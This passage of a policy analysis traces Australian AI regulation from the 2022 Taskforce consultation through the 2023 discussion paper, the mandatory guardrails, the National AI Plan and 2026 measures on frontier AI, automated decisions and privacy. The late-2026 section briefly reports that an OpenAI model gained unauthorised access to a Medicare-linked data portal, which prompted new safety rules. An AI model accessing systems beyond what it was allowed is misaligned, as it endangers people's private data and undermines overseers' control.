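Some respondents wanted to rule out particular uses. Digital Rights Watch called for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance until strong protections were in place. The UNSW Allens Hub considered it inappropriate to identify faces automatically on a large scale or to base criminal sentences purely on predictions from data. The AMA accepted AI in healthcare but insisted that the final decision on treatment rest with the patient and the medical professional.

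Gradient Institute was wary of relying on intuition to judge whether a use of AI is appropriate. It imagined ten expert surgeons who disagree about whether a patient should have a life-or-death operation. An AI weights each surgeon's opinion by how long that surgeon's similar patients lived after the same kind of decision, then recommends the option with the most weight. A patient who wanted to live as long as possible might reasonably prefer this to any one surgeon's advice. The example shows that a decision attributed to a machine may be built from human judgements. It is consistent with the AMA's rule, since the patient can still choose. Gradient thought that whether a use is appropriate depends on the feasible alternatives, including how well humans would do the job, and on what the people affected think.

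### Who should be responsible

The UNSW Allens Hub said robodebt showed that the government had not followed existing guidelines on automated decisions. It thought stronger, independent oversight might be necessary. The Law Council asked the Taskforce to consider models for an oversight body, and the AMA proposed a national governance structure that would include doctors, patients, lawyers and specialists in health data. CPRC wanted the authorities to monitor emerging technologies and enforce the law without waiting for complaints, and wanted businesses to owe consumers a duty of care over their data.

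The Australian Banking Association preferred guidance from the existing privacy regulator. It pointed to a scheme in which Norway's regulator works with AI developers on GDPR compliance and then publishes what they did, so that other companies can learn from it. The association also asked the government to take account of companies' commercial and reputational reasons to behave well.

Business submissions disagreed about suppliers' responsibilities. BSA distinguished between the developer that builds an AI system and the deployer that uses it. If a developer sells the same trained model to many customers, BSA thought it should do most of the risk management during design and development, then share responsibility with the deployer after deployment. If a developer trains a custom model on a customer's data, BSA thought the customer should bear most of the responsibility. It thought contracts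 would often be the most efficient way for businesses to divide this work between them.

That division makes some sense, because the developer of a general-purpose tool may not know how a customer uses it. It also suits an association of software companies. The Australian Banking Association warned that many businesses would buy their AI from vendors, and that regulation might need to consider how much bargaining power an Australian buyer has. A small lender can't negotiate much with a global cloud provider, so if responsibility is left to the contract, the provider's standard terms may in practice decide who bears it. Diversity Council Australia's *Submission to Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* proposes a stricter approach, requiring vendors to show that their products conform to the AI Ethics Principles. ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering,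 wanted regulation to cover the data that developers use, including its validation and diversity.

### Where business and civil society agreed

Almost nobody in either camp wanted to start with a completely new body of AI law. BSA, the banks, Gradient Institute and the UNSW Allens Hub wanted the government to clarify or repair existing law. BSA and the banks hoped this would make new duties unnecessary, while the academics expected it to create some. Digital Rights Watch, too, thought stronger privacy law could prevent many of the harms.

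Many submissions also supported holding automated decisions to the same standards as human ones. The Australian Banking Association accepted that customers should be able to challenge a decision and that AI should not be a "black box", provided businesses didn't have to reveal proprietary algorithms. Digital Rights Watch asked agencies to explain in plain language how a system works, which is compatible with the association's position.

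On adoption, KPMG was closer to the Taskforce's critics than to the Taskforce. It thought regulation should mainly aim to encourage beneficial uses and discourage harmful ones, not solely to promote more use.

The most specific agreement was on impact assessments for high-risk systems. BSA had published its own method for carrying them out. Its examples of high risk, such as decisions affecting access to employment, overlapped with those of Digital Rights Watch. But BSA wanted the government to offer incentives for the assessments, while Digital Rights Watch wanted the law to require them.

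## From the 2022 paper to the Safe and Responsible AI process

### The change of government

Labor won the election on 21 May 2022, and Anthony Albanese became prime minister two days later. On 1 June the new government issued Administrative Arrangements Orders, which set out the policy areas each department handles. Ed Husic became minister for industry and science the same day. On 1 July digital economy policy moved from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to Husic's department, which also took over the consultation page.

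Neither the Taskforce's promised discussion paper nor the Digital Age Policy Framework seems to have appeared. The consultation page has no follow-up paper, and Digital Rights Watch called the Taskforce "former" in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023). Officials may have kept working on either document internally, but the framework belonged to the previous government's digital strategy, and Labor had no particular reason to finish it.

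### The 2023 discussion paper

On 1 June 2023, exactly a year after the orders, Husic released a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It contained options for reform as well as questions, so its form was roughly what the Taskforce had promised for 2022.

The immediate reasons for the discussion paper were more recent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the Taskforce's consultation closed, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited its impact as a sign that AI was becoming more powerful and popular. Alongside the discussion paper, Husic released a report by the National Science and Technology Council on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the discussion paper as building on that report.

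The industry department defined AI broadly. According to *Mind the Gap*, a summary by the law firm Cornwalls, the definition ranged from simple rules-based algorithms to neural networks, and the paper also covered ADM that used no AI. Robodebt's averaging might well count as AI under that definition, though few people would call it that.

The department also put forward a draft risk-based approach, which sorted AI into tiers and set stricter safeguards for higher risks. Seven of the 20 questions were about this approach, including whether it should be voluntary or compulsory and how it might apply to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

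Digital Rights Watch liked the general idea but thought the tiers were too crude, because they mixed up the risks of a technology with the risks of a particular use. Road law separates the two, with safety standards for cars and speed limits for drivers. The same language model might summarise a report in one office and assess a benefit claim in another, so it is hard to see which tier the model should go in. The group also pointed out that officials would have to predict a system's harms to choose its tier, and that a system's behaviour can change when it gets new data.

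The Gradient Institute also thought the draft failed to match controls to the risks of each application, and complained that the department had ignored new dangers to public safety from the most capable "frontier" models. Digital Rights Watch, by contrast, urged the department not to let talk of existential risk distract it from harms that were already happening, and thought much of the hype served AI companies. Both organisations had wanted stronger safeguards in 2022, but they now disagreed about which risks mattered most.

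### How the questions changed

Half of the Taskforce's ten questions in 2022 were directly about barriers, innovation or adoption. In 2023 the industry department asked which risks existing law failed to cover, rather than which laws were holding AI back. It also asked whether the public and private sectors needed different rules, and whether to ban any high-risk uses completely.

Both consultations asked about foreign approaches and about uses that might be unacceptable. The Taskforce had asked about technology neutrality, and the later consultation asked a roughly similar question about when general solutions work better than technology-specific ones. It also asked about transparency and public trust, which the Taskforce had discussed but not asked about.

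The 2023 list has no equivalent to the Taskforce's question about whether more automated decisions would harm vulnerable groups. None of its 20 questions mentions ADM by name or asks how someone could get a decision reviewed, even though the 2023 paper's scope included ADM. A respondent mainly worried about another robodebt would have had to raise that concern under a general question, such as the one on responsible AI in government agencies.

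Digital Rights Watch said the Taskforce's paper had focused too heavily on reducing regulatory barriers for economic gain, and welcomed the new paper for also considering responsibility, safeguards and trust.

The department kept the economic goal but looked for a different way to reach it. In 2023 it asked how to increase trust so that more people would use AI, and how bans would affect the technology sector and exports. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) records the concern in the discussion paper that AI adoption was still relatively low. *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper*, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, endorses what the institute took to be the policy's intent, that good regulation builds trust and trust lets the economy benefit from AI. The Taskforce had made the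 same argument in 2022.

### Did the 2022 submissions have any influence?

There is clear continuity between the two consultations. The same policy function was involved in both, their subjects overlapped, and at least two organisations, Digital Rights Watch and the Gradient Institute, responded to both.

It is much harder to show that anyone used the 2022 submissions. Husic's launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, does not mention the earlier consultation. Husic presented the new paper as building on Labor's own commitment to responsible AI, and credited Labor's advocacy in opposition for the AI Ethics Principles. The industry department's notice also mentions those principles, then moves straight to ChatGPT. Ministers don't usually advertise the work of the government they replaced, so the omission is only weak evidence that officials ignored the submissions.

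A little evidence points the other way. Digital Rights Watch cited its 2022 submission in its 2023 one. A 2024 paper from the industry department includes "previous consultations" among its sources of information. That could cover the 2022 consultation, but the department may have meant only the 2023 one.

The new questions were also closer to what the Taskforce's critics had wanted. The 2022 submissions may have influenced this change, but a change of government, the arrival of ChatGPT and the progress of the EU's AI Act could also explain it. The 2023 paper might have looked much the same without the submissions.

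### Mandatory guardrails and the National AI Plan

The 2023 consultation closed on 4 August, nine days later than first planned. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls and more than 200 took part in roundtables. HSF Kramer (2023) found that AI companies and other industry respondents disagreed about how Australia should govern AI. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* confirms that the department published every non-confidential submission.

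In its January 2024 interim response, the government accepted that existing regulation did not fully deal with the risks of AI. It wanted testing, transparency and accountability in high-risk settings, and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. It also set up a temporary group of experts to advise on binding rules.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposals that September in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" and proposed ten mandatory guardrails, binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. These organisations would have to test their systems before and during use, tell users and others in the supply chain how the systems worked, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The department also proposed principles for deciding which uses were high-risk.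 Its examples of low-risk uses included planning parcel deliveries and monitoring the weather. It sought views on how to treat general-purpose models, which have no single use.

It offered three ways to make the guardrails law. Parliament could amend existing laws sector by sector, pass framework legislation and amend other laws to fit it, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Most of the published 2022 submissions had leaned towards the first option. By 2023, however, Digital Rights Watch also wanted a standalone AI law, because it thought amendments alone could not deal with the scale of the risks.

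The department argued for the guardrails on much the same grounds as the Taskforce had argued for removing barriers. It said that low public trust was slowing adoption and that the guardrails would give businesses more regulatory certainty. Because the same two arguments supported quite different policies, they are a poor guide to how much regulation a government will choose.

The government did not legislate the guardrails. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Husic had left the portfolio in May 2025. The plan was fairly close to what the software companies and banks had asked for in 2022, but this resemblance is no stronger evidence of influence than the earlier one.

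### The position in late 2026

The policy changed again within eight months. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Albanese (2026) announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to follow in early 2027. He said the government's response had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and set up an Office of AI to coordinate it. The office is in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so central responsibility for AI policy has returned to the department that ran the 2022 consultation.

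At that point the standards mostly covered large data centres, their use of power and water, and artists' control over the use of their work to train AI. Albanese also said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk. In August, Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI more generally, including whether existing law was adequate and what the barriers to adoption were, and gave it until 30 November to report.

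In September, OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Albanese then announced tougher safety rules on 10 November, including a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute, a body within the industry department, would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

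The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider changes to criminal law, such as an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Accepting this recommendation does not commit the government to creating the offence. Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor but argued that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

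These plans cover different companies from the 2024 guardrails. A lender that builds its own credit-scoring model might have had duties under the guardrails, but neither it nor a welfare agency that averages income with a simple formula is a frontier AI company. The new regulator may make another Medicare breach less likely, but nothing announced so far would give it power over a scheme like robodebt.

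### Automated decisions by government

Reform of government ADM proceeded separately. The royal commission into robodebt reported in 2023, while the Safe and Responsible AI consultation was still open, and made two recommendations on automation. The Attorney-General's Department reproduced both in its November 2024 consultation paper.

Recommendation 17.1 was that the Commonwealth consider legislating a consistent framework for automation in government services. People affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review. Departments should say on their websites that they use ADM and explain in plain language how it works. They should also make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. This goes further than the Taskforce's minimum standard for explaining decisions, because outsiders could check a rule before it affected anyone.

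In recommendation 17.2, the commission proposed that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit ADM, including for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Law Council had made similar suggestions in 2022. The similarity doesn't show that the commission took its ideas from the earlier consultation, because anyone who had studied robodebt closely might have reached the same conclusions.

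The Attorney-General's Department, which leads the work on the framework, found 46 instances of legislation authorising ADM, which Parliament had added piecemeal since 2001. Some simply allow a computer to make decisions, while others include safeguards, so a person's protection depends partly on which Act the agency is using. The department said that ADM should not displace rights of review and that agencies should be open about how their systems work. It gave drone noise certificates as an example of suitable automation, because a system can approve low-risk applications automatically. An error could result in approval of a drone that is too noisy, but it would not leave the applicant with a false debt.

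In both recommendations, the commission asked the government only to consider acting, and the government agreed to consider it. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed the framework as something to develop, three years after the royal commission and 20 months after the department published its consultation paper. Existing ADM provisions were to stay in force in the meantime.

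Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, moved first, introducing a private bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, lists it as before Parliament. According to the site's machine-written summary, federal agencies would have to assess the risks of significant automated actions, explain decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. That would turn the Taskforce's view that ADM rarely suits such decisions into something close to a legal rule. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support, but it gives ministers a draft to adopt or improve.

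### The privacy duty

The first new legal duty on ADM comes from privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies the automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests.

The duty can apply to ordinary software as well as AI, even if a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains. The privacy regulator's guidance, announced in the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), likewise covers programs that "make or inform" decisions. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an official approve the computer's answer.

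It requires organisations to reveal much less. The Attorney-General's Department describes it as a duty to disclose the types of personal information that may go into automated decisions. If this duty had applied in 2015, the welfare agency might have had to disclose that a computer program used tax records to help identify overpayments, but it might not have had to disclose the averaging. Publishing the business rules, as the royal commission recommended, would have revealed the averaging.

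A second round of privacy reform may go further. The Attorney-General's Department has published a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 for comment. Ford explains in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that organisations would have to assess whether their handling of data is fair and reasonable in practice. Depending on the final wording, this requirement could let a regulator question a rule like income averaging directly, even if the agency had fully disclosed its use of tax data.
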